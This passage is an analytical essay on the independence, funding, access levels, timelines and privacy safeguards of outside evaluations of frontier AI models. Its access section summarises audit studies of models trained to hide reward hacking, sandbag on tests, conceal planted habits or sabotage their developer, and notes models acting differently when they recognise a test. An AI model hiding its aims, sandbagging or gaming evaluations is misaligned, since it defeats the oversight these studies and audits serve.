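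Few companies build frontier models, and an evaluator that specialises in one danger is unlikely to work for all of them. A strict limit on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one developer could therefore put specialist evaluators out of business or push the work towards large accountancy and consulting firms. These firms would easily meet the limit because any AI developer would be a small client, but they may know much less about models.

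Income from other sources makes an evaluator less dependent on each client. If an evaluator received half its money from public grants, four equal clients would provide 12.5% each, and six would provide 8.3% each. A pooled fund would go further. Every developer of a covered model would pay a fee into it and a public body would pay the evaluators, so no developer could reward an evaluator for a good report or punish it for a bad one. If the fee were proportional to revenue, M's company, with $300 million a year, would pay a hundredth of what a company with $30 billion paid. The Gujarat experiment paid its auditors from a pooled fund, but the researchers had raised the money, so the experiment did not test whether an industry would accept a permanent charge.

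A simpler reform is to pay evaluators before they report. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required payment in advance. Advance payment prevents a client from withholding the fee after a bad result, although the client can still hire a different evaluator next time.

METR is funded mainly by donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates* page. This fundraising shows that an evaluator can pay its staff without developers' fees, at least while philanthropists are interested. METR does, however, use large numbers of free tokens to run the companies' models. Its funders may also have interests in AI companies. METR lists recommendations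 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support, and the fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. A rule about developers' employees does not cover their investors, though this link does not show that anyone influenced METR's work.

### Shares, jobs and friendships

A rule on shares should cover individual evaluators as well as the organisation they work for. Many capable evaluators used to work for AI companies, which pay their staff partly in shares. A former employee of M's developer who still holds its shares would lose money if a bad report delayed M. That person could sell the shares or stay out of the evaluation, but shares in a private company can be difficult to sell, so staying out is often the only practical choice. The rule should also cover shares in competitors, because an evaluator who holds them might gain from a bad report.

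AI developers can also invest in evaluators. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of OpenAI's evaluators, and Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. A competitor's stake in an evaluator may not affect the evaluator's work, but readers of its reports should know about the stake.

Business partnerships are a harder case. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of the company's evaluators. In December 2025 the two companies launched a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Claude. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping customers adopt Claude, so it has a reason not to alarm them. American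 rules would stop an accounting firm from auditing a company with which it had such a close business relationship.

Developers can also offer evaluators jobs. While METR was assessing Anthropic in 2026, one member of its team was discussing a role there, and later declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. A cooling-off period would stop developers from hiring people who had recently evaluated them. Twelve months seems reasonable, but even that would keep some researchers out of an already small profession, because they would have to give up a year of job offers from the best employers in their field.

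Friendships between evaluators and AI company staff are the hardest ties to regulate. The blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. For example, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

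Some psychologists doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In the Gujarat experiment, the same auditors became more honest when their incentives changed, which gives some reason for optimism. But their ties to the plants were commercial, and changing incentives may have less effect on how people judge their friends. Specialists in AI safety often study and work together before some join AI companies and others evaluate those companies, so a ban on all social ties would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. The best compromise for now is probably to disclose these ties and assign the most sensitive judgements to evaluators who don't have them.

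### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff had received company equipment and desks. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

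OpenAI had supported outside tests of individual models since GPT-4's launch. In mid-November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced broader agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor agrees on a scope with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Dependency | What the agreements change | What remains |
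|---|---|---|
| Money | METR takes no fee from either company | Free use of models; some other evaluators have commercial ties |
| Selection | Nothing | Each developer chose its own evaluators |
| Continued access | Evaluators see more, and for longer | The access is voluntary, and the developer influences the scope |
| Publication | Evaluators with the strongest terms publish their own conclusions | Redactions at both companies; requests for delay at OpenAI |

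For its first large report on Anthropic under such terms, METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

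METR published that conclusion freely, but readers cannot check it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

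Anthropic also narrowed the work midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It does not appear to have been suppressing a bad result, since METR had not yet reached a conclusion, but the change shows that a company can influence which questions a report answers even without a veto over the report. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

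METR still published a conclusion that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Gyges, writing before the agreement took effect, argued that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The point about authority is correct, and the comparison with bank supervisors fails here because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. But an evaluator without legal authority can still inform the public, and officials who have such authority, if it can publish enough.

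Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish their evidence and methods as well as their conclusions, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and tough. She argues that this makes it much harder for a company to get away with using an evaluator that is too friendly. By that standard, the November report was a step back from an earlier pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's report on the pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may be partly due to the subject, since details of how a company speeds up its research are unusually valuable to competitors.

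A standard contract for all developers could reduce these problems. It could set the questions before work begins, give the developer a short period to request redactions, and require a reason for each request. A neutral reviewer with security clearance could settle disputes, and a regulator could receive the unredacted report. The contract could also state when a developer may end an evaluator's access and require the developer to publish its reasons.

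Delays in publication need a firm limit. Suppose M's evaluator finished its report on 1 March, two weeks before M's planned release, and the company obtained a 30-day delay. The public would learn of any danger more than two weeks after M went on sale. A delay makes sense when a report describes an unfixed software flaw, but the evaluator could publish its main conclusion at once and the details later.

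### How developers can shape the rules

A company can also make an arrangement look stricter than it is. Casper and colleagues call this cosmetic compliance and expect it where the law has no clear requirements. M's company could hire a respected evaluator, let it study one minor danger for a week, and name the evaluator in every announcement. Readers could detect this if the report stated what the evaluator had asked to examine and what the company had refused.

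Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. It is harder to see because it affects the rules themselves. Casper and colleagues write that companies may bring it about by revealing only the information that helps them, funding favourable research, deciding which auditors get privileged access, or helping to write audit criteria. Casper and colleagues also cite sociologists of law who find that the organisations a law is meant to control often end up deciding what it means in practice. Companies have plenty of room to do this in AI because its standards are still unsettled.

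In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. If lawmakers had accepted it, they would have written the limits of outside testing into law.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to help write standards, because they know the most about the models and a standard written without them might measure the wrong things. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed ways to measure how capable models are becoming. Their suggestions may be good, but there is a risk that each company will prefer measures on which it does well. Regulators can guard against this by publishing companies' submissions and paying independent experts to comment on them, since few outsiders can otherwise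 spare the time.

Evaluators can also become attached to the rules. METR helped develop the idea of tying a company's safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. METR now reviews how some of those developers manage their risks. It is well qualified to do so, but an organisation may find it hard to conclude that an approach it helped invent does not work. For a similar reason, accounting rules generally forbid accountants from auditing systems they designed. For AI, it would be enough for people who had no part in the original idea to do some of the reviews.

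### Public agencies can lose their independence too

Giving the work to a government does not solve the problem of independence, because an agency that cannot understand a product without the maker's help will find it hard to contradict the maker. The FAA needed Boeing's engineers, even though it did not depend on Boeing's money. In October 2018, weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, Congress passed a law the industry had lobbied for, which widened the role of manufacturers in certification.

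Bank supervision, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, has had a similar problem. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its failures before the financial crisis. Beim found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw. They had the legal powers that METR lacks, but they worked alongside bankers every day and relied on them for information. Six people who spend a year at Anthropic could come to share its view of what counts as an acceptable risk, whoever pays them. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, but they would lose some of the familiarity with the company that makes them useful.

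Governments also have interests. Ministers may want a national company to succeed, and some agencies, like the NSA, want to use the models they test. A testing agency would be better protected from these interests if its director served a fixed term, its income came from a levy instead of a yearly budget vote, and the law required it to publish at least the reasons for its decisions.

Another protection is to have one body choose the evaluators, another collect the fees, and a third check a sample of the results. A developer would then have to influence all three. But there are so few specialists that the same people may advise all three bodies. METR already assesses the leading developers, receives money from the UK AI Security Institute, and works under contract for the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

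## How much of the model the evaluator must see

Even an independent evaluator can miss a danger if it can only prompt the model and read the replies. Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access, and researchers have now tested parts of their argument. The results support it more strongly for some kinds of access than for others.

### Levels of access

Black-box access means the evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. To test whether Model M would help someone attack a hospital's computers, the evaluator would write requests and vary their wording, perhaps using another model to generate thousands of versions.

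Grey-box access also shows the evaluator some of the model's inner workings, often the probability of each possible next word. Suppose M refused a dangerous request but had a 30% chance of starting its reply with "Sure". An evaluator who can read the probabilities would see that figure in one attempt, while a black-box evaluator would need about 320 attempts to estimate it to within five percentage points (1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05², at 95% confidence).

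With white-box access, the evaluator can retrain the model and inspect all of its inner workings. These include the weights, the activations (numbers the model computes while processing text) and the gradients, which measure how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output. With what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, evaluators can run the same procedures on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights.

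Outside-the-box access gives the evaluator information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model. It does not let the evaluator query the model, so evaluators usually need one of the other kinds of access as well.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Standard tests, handwritten attempts to defeat safeguards, automated trial and error |
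| Grey-box | Some inner information, such as word probabilities | More exact measurement, and searches guided by the probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Use of all inner workings, but no copy of the weights | Searches guided by gradients, study of activations, retraining |
| White-box | Everything inside the model | The same, plus copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results | Checks of the data and methods, and better-aimed tests |

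### What a clean record proves

An evaluator who sees one bad answer knows that a model can fail, but cannot rule out failure from any finite number of good answers. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 10,000 requests and every answer is harmless. If the model actually failed three times in every 10,000 requests, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no harmful answers (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05), so the evaluator could not confidently rule out a failure rate that high. If customers sent the model a million requests a day, about 300 of the answers would be harmful.

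Even this conclusion holds only if the test requests resemble the ones customers will send. It does not cover attackers, who look for the rare wording that works. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more such prompts than particles in the known universe. Evaluators therefore have to guess which prompts matter.

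Inner access doesn't remove this problem, but it reduces guesswork in the search. An evaluator with gradients can see which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to failing. Casper and colleagues note that outsiders already use this advantage, since researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones. Evaluators with inner access can also test a model's filters separately from the model, and retrain the model to check whether an ability the developer tried to remove is still there.

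Background information helps evaluators decide what to test. If a developer hired a narrow group of people to write its training examples, evaluators can test for that group's biases. If the developer tested the model only in English, evaluators can concentrate on other languages. Researchers who examined some widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Access to the developer's code also saves evaluators time, because finding the right settings for retraining a model can take weeks or months.

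Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of access to a model's internals with the example of testing whether M panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, an evaluator could tell M in some conversations that the user is conservative and in others that the user is liberal, then compare the answers. Matching answers would show only that M behaved well in those conversations. With access to activations, the evaluator could instead train a classifier, a small program, to predict the user's politics from M's internal state. If no classifier could do this, M would have no basis for treating the two groups differently, which would be stronger evidence than any collection of answers.

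The example is more useful as a logical argument than as a practical test, because a capable model almost certainly encodes a user's politics when the user mentions them. The classifier would therefore usually succeed, but this would show only that M has the information, not that M uses it to flatter anyone.

### Evaluations that change the model

Che and colleagues measured what evaluators gain from modifying a model. They started with a small open model from Meta with eight billion parameters and used eight methods to make it "unlearn" hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the lost knowledge with five methods that changed only the input and six that changed the model's weights or internal state.

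The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice biology test. After one of the unlearning methods, it scored 26%, about as well as guessing. The best method for recovering the knowledge through inputs alone raised the score to 28%, while the best method that changed the model raised it to 66%. A black-box evaluator would have wrongly reported that the knowledge was gone.

Retraining recovered at least as much as the best input-only method on 64 of the 65 models. Researchers from UK AISI also tried a private method that most of their co-authors could not see, and retraining matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The second comparison is more convincing because Casper, an author of both papers, already favoured deeper access, and keeping the method private made it harder for the team to arrange a favourable result.

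For an open-weight model, or one that customers can retrain, such a test shows directly what users could do. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, the test gives a cautious upper estimate of the danger. If M could explain how to grow a pathogen only after retraining, and no customer could retrain it, a strict rule might block M because of an ability that only someone who stole the model could use. The experiments used versions of one small model, and larger models may behave differently.

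### Looking for planted behaviour

Finding out whether a model is hiding something is harder. Researchers study this by planting a secret in a model and asking other people to find it. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published one such exercise, in which they had trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and not to admit that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the aim. In a later exercise, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

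Comparing a handful of teams cannot settle how much access matters, because the more successful team may have had better people. The game is also difficult to repeat, since a team that knows the answer cannot play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, avoided these problems by giving Marks's game to AI auditors. A single auditor solved it 13% of the time. Running many auditors in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools, which turn a model's activations into something a reader can understand, and a search through the training data were key to winning. This supports giving evaluators both inner and background access, though the researchers had developed their auditors on the same game, which may have inflated the results.

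In a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 concerning habits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses at the habit. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many openings for the target model to continue, and did not require access to the target's inner workings.

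White-box tools helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from about 40% to 47% on average. On the others, they made little difference or lowered it, partly because the investigator followed false leads from misleading output. In one version of the experiment, chat alone exposed a planted habit of scepticism about AI laws in one of 16 attempts, an interpretability tool exposed it in eight, and two of the improved black-box tools exposed it in 15. On the hardest models to audit, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points.

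These results count against the simple argument that deeper access is always better. But to use the successful black-box tools, the investigator had to be able to write the beginning of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or give it plain text to continue. Chat products don't normally allow this, so a developer could grant "black-box access" and still rule out the best black-box methods. The investigator was also a fairly weak model by late-2026 standards, and human specialists may make better use of white-box tools.

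*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic limitation in August. It tested whether AI agents could predict if a particular change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents only read the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools for reading activations. The tools gave no advantage. The tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect, and that link is also missing in the flattery example.

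Karvonen and colleagues do not conclude that the tools are useless. Most of the behaviours they studied were simple, such as coding mistakes, and anyone able to query the model could have checked the answers directly. Developers mainly use the tools where no such check exists, such as when judging whether a model knew it was concealing something. But until the tools pass a test that can be checked, the researchers would treat the tools' findings about causes as only suggestive.

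Anthropic has also tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is only weak evidence that the audit would catch a model that conceals its aims.

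The evidence for letting evaluators retrain a model is therefore stronger than the evidence for letting them read its activations. Searching the training data helped in Marks's game, and controlling the form of the conversation helped in the larger test. A regulator writing access rules could reasonably require all three kinds of access and make access to activations optional, unless the evaluator suspects sandbagging. Outside researchers still need some access to activations, or only developers will be able to improve the tools that use them.

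### O'Neil's defence of black-box audits

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, read Casper and colleagues' paper hoping to learn what more she could do with deeper access, but was not impressed. Her reply on the blog mathbabe, *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), disputed all five limitations the paper listed. She mainly argued that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not why. If an algorithm treats black patients badly, the auditor should show that it does and leave the engineers to look for the cause. An auditor who also repaired systems would have a conflict of interest, because they would profit from finding problems they could fix.

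She also denied that black-box auditors have to guess at relevant inputs. Her own audits use all the historical data she can get, so they measure how a system treated real people. She considers explanations of how algorithms "think" almost always nonsense, and she doesn't care how a system reasons if it consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

O'Neil is right about systems that have been in use for some time and whose harm appears in ordinary decisions. New York City's hiring auditors, for example, can calculate an impact ratio without seeing a tool's weights. Statistical inference from a clean record also works here, because past applicants are a fair guide to future ones.

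Casper and colleagues are right about models that nobody has used yet and about harms that are rare, deliberate or concealed. A model has no historical data before release. Its most dangerous user may be one person in a million who tries hundreds of wordings, and a single success could cause a catastrophe. A record of good behaviour is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In these cases, the cause of good behaviour matters even to an auditor who won't fix anything, because it affects whether that behaviour will continue.

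The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. O'Neil's audits depend on historical records that come from the company or from a regulator that demands them. An outsider who could only chat with the model would not have these records, and Casper and colleagues would count at least some of them as outside-the-box access.

### Three levels for the European code

The European Union's code of practice requires developers to give evaluators access, but mostly leaves the amount to be judged case by case. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, evaluators must get "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", to activations, gradients and chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data and past test results. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and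 necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which a company and its evaluator could interpret very differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) still uses the code's terms as a benchmark for the testing of eight developers' models, including those of Meta, which refused to sign the code.

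In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to define "appropriate" more precisely in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combine them into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
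|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, including to a version without refusal training; chains of thought; filters on or off | Retraining on the evaluator's own data; word probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations and gradients; freer retraining; direct tests of the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data; instructions and tools given to the model; how well its safeguards work; statements about internal tests | Methods of internal tests; settings used in the product | Detailed make-up of the training data; full internal reports; data used for safety training |
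| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Exceptional gains, or when release depends on the result |
| Term in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues count retraining on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count all retraining as white-box. An evaluator's report should therefore list what its staff could do with the model, since the term "grey-box" alone could mislead a reader.

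The scheme gives companies and evaluators something definite to negotiate over. If M's company says it gave AL2 access but did not let the evaluator retrain M, anyone can see that the claim is false. Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide AL2 access, and they cite precedents for most of it. OpenAI had let evaluators retrain a model on their own data, and OpenAI and Anthropic had given British and American government testers details of their filters.

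Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum that the code requires, but this match is less certain. The code also calls for "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation, gives retraining as an example, and requires evaluators to match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. If M's customers could retrain it, an evaluator limited to AL1 would have fewer means than an attacker. AL2 therefore seems the safer reading of the minimum for any model that users can retrain or download. The levels also differ less in time than in other respects. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 evaluators as lacking the time to repeat tests or design new ones, but their table gives AL1 the same 20-day minimum as AL2.

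Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation results, as it always would if governments required a model to pass before release. But they also say that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model when they wrote. METR's employee-like access to Anthropic, which began in October 2026, may go further than earlier arrangements, but a rule for the whole industry would require evaluators and developers to do routinely what hardly anyone has done. Developers are reluctant to give such access mainly because of the risk of leaks, so they would need secure ways to provide it.

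METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with roughly AL1 access. OpenAI provided the final version and a "railfree" version through an interface, along with the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR's list of what it received did not include word probabilities, activations or the ability to retrain the model.

### Twenty business days, or a week

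According to the code, evaluators need enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results, and "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, also says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems.

According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week with the models in 2025, and for Sonnet 4.5 both Apollo Research and UK AISI had less. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen found that OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 on 10 July, four weeks before its release on 7 August. This was apparently the longest documented period for any recent model, and METR actively tested GPT-5 for three of those weeks.

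The time evaluators were given still varied widely in 2026. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, or six business days. OpenAI switched off its filters for biological content during the test. The model beat every human expert's score on written questions, but SecureBio found the results on longer practical tasks less conclusive. The short testing period could well explain the difference, because practical tasks take longer to set up and repeat, although there may have been other reasons. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the public safety report that accompanied the model, on 23 April, and access until then would have given SecureBio ten more business days.

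Government officials had about a month with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, and the American framework allows 30 days, which is about 21 or 22 business days. The code's 20 business days were therefore achievable in 2026, but a specialist private evaluator could still get only a week.

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt existing ones, build tools for the particular model or repeat failed tests. They mostly find obvious problems. Longer periods take more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release, and the model can change so much in the meantime that the version tested is materially different from the final product.

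### An access request for Model M

Suppose M's company plans to give the model to its first partners on Monday 1 March 2027. It has asked an outside evaluator to test whether M can find serious flaws in hospital software. The evaluator asks for access from 18 January. Ignoring public holidays, 20 business days would then end on 12 February, which leaves the company two weeks to fix problems and have the evaluator check the repairs. The evaluator requests:

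- the version the company intends to release, and one without refusal training, with filters that the evaluator can switch off;
- M's chains of thought and word probabilities, and the ability to begin M's replies;
- permission to retrain M on the evaluator's own examples;
- the instructions and tools M will have in the product, and a list of topics related to hacking in its training data;
- the methods and results of the company's own hacking tests, including any that conflicted;
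- enough computing time to repeat long tests, and an engineer who can answer questions;
- written notice of any change to M during the test.

This is close to AL2. The evaluator does not ask for activations because access to them would increase the risk of a leak and has shown little benefit so far, but it reserves the right to request them if M appears to be performing below its ability. The company might object that AL1 is enough because M is modest by current standards. That argument would be fair for a minor update to a model that evaluators had already examined, but it is weaker for the first release of a model that may find flaws in hospital software.

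If the company cut the period to five business days, the evaluator would lose more than three-quarters of the useful work, because setup and write-up would still take time.

| Work | With 20 days | With 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to M, check the tools, run standard tests | Days 1–2 | Days 1–2 |
| Adapt the tests and build tools for M | Days 3–7 | None |
| Run the main tests, retrain M and test again | Days 8–14 | Days 3–4, without retraining |
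| Read the records and repeat faulty tests | Days 15–17 | None |
| Analyse the results and write the report | Days 18–20 | Day 5 |

The longer calendar has ten days of main and repeated tests, and the shorter one has two. Suppose the evaluator's staff can run and check five attempts a day at breaking into a copy of a hospital network, and M succeeds in 5% of attempts. The evaluator misses the ability if M never succeeds. The chance of that is 0.95^10, or about 60%, over the shorter calendar's ten attempts, and 0.95^50, or about 8%, over the longer one's 50. If the week spent on better tools doubled M's success rate to 10%, the chance of a miss over 50 attempts would fall to about 0.5%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since M may fail repeatedly for the same reason, so repetition probably helps less than calculated here and better tools matter more.

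A short test can also make M look more dangerous than it is. If somebody left a password in the test network by mistake, M could get in without finding a flaw. An evaluator with time to read the records would notice, but one with only a day to write the report might not. The company therefore has its own reason to allow more time.

If the company still insisted on five days, the evaluator could recover some of the loss by setting up its tools on an earlier model from the same company, reading the documents before access began, and using word probabilities to measure more with fewer queries. It could do little about the missing retraining, so it would have to state in its report that nobody outside the company had checked whether retraining would bring back abilities that M's safety training had suppressed.

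The 20-day plan also has a weakness, because the company might keep training M after 18 January. If the changes were small, the evaluator could repeat the most important tests on the final version in a day or two, during the two weeks before release. If the company had retrained M substantially, the evaluator would have to redo most of the work, and the partners would have to wait.

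## Protecting the model and the tests while access is given

The access that Model M's evaluator requested could do harm if it leaked. A version of M without refusal training would comply with criminals' requests, and Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use word probabilities to work out parts of a model's design. The evaluator also takes a risk, because if M's company can read the test questions, it can train M on them, and the evaluator may need months to write new ones.

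Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information that the evaluator requires. P_E and R_M are the evaluator's secrets and the owner's requirements. The problem is mutual when both pairs overlap:

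P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Evaluators need much of what developers want to keep from competitors, including weights, training data and training methods. A developer needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and guarding its access, but it has no real need to see the test questions. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch everything the evaluator does, which exposes the questions. If the developer could get it another way, much of the conflict would disappear.

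### What a leaked test does to the result

Leaked questions can bias results in either direction. If M has learned the answers to a hacking test, it will look more dangerous than it is. If the company has trained M to refuse the exact requests in a test of safeguards, it will look safer than it is. Suppose M would comply with 100 of an evaluator's 500 harmful requests, or 20%. If a representative half of the requests leaked and the company trained M to refuse those, M would comply with only 50, and the evaluator would report 10%. M could still comply with 20% of requests the company had never seen.

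Test questions can leak without bad intent, because a developer that records traffic to its models may later train on those records. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Some developers offer "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify it. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

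A developer can sometimes cheat on a test by knowing only its method. Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and cut pollution properly only during the test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that this would have been harder if the company had known less about the procedure. They add that an AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model under test, so it could supply a different version. They propose giving each version an arbitrary identifier, so that evaluators and customers could check whether they had the same model without learning anything else about it. The identifier would need some technical link to the weights, because otherwise the developer could attach the same one to two different models.

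### Remote analysis and practice copies

With de facto white-box access, M's evaluator could send the company 300 training examples and 200 questions. The company's servers would retrain M on the examples and return its answers, so the evaluator would never hold the weights. Casper and colleagues point to OpenAI's retraining service for GPT-3.5 as a simple precedent, though a full audit would need a much more flexible interface.

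Keeping the weights on the server is not enough to keep them secret. Casper and colleagues write that an evaluator could safely see a small subset of the weights, but that some other outputs might allow someone to reconstruct the model. The interface therefore has to limit both what it stores and what it returns.

Limiting how much data an evaluator's connection can carry out of the company each day would make the model's weights harder to steal. M's 200 billion active parameters take up 400 gigabytes at two bytes each, so copying them at one gigabyte a day would take more than a year. The limit would hardly affect honest work, because ten thousand answers of a thousand words each come to about 0.06 gigabytes. It would not protect trade secrets, however, because a description of a new training method might fit on one page.

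Casper and colleagues also describe a scheme in which the evaluator gets complete access to a mock model and mock data, which behave like the real ones but contain nothing secret. The evaluator writes and debugs its tests on these, then submits them to run on the real model. This reduces the time outsiders spend with the real model and probably saves evaluators some days of setup. But the developer sees the tests, because it reads and approves the evaluator's code before running it. Retraining through a remote interface has the same drawback, since the examples an evaluator sends show the developer what it is looking for.

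### Sealed computers

A secure enclave is a sealed computing environment that even the owner of the computer cannot read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which let the chip sign statements that anyone can check against the manufacturer's certificates. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. The chip also takes a digital fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the full set of fingerprints. The developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprints match the software they agreed to run before sending in the model and the test questions. After the program runs, the enclave sends the results to whoever the two sides chose and erases its contents.

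A problem remains when the program itself contains secrets, such as the developer's code for running its model. *Double Blind Evals* proposes letting each side hide parts of its code, provided the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

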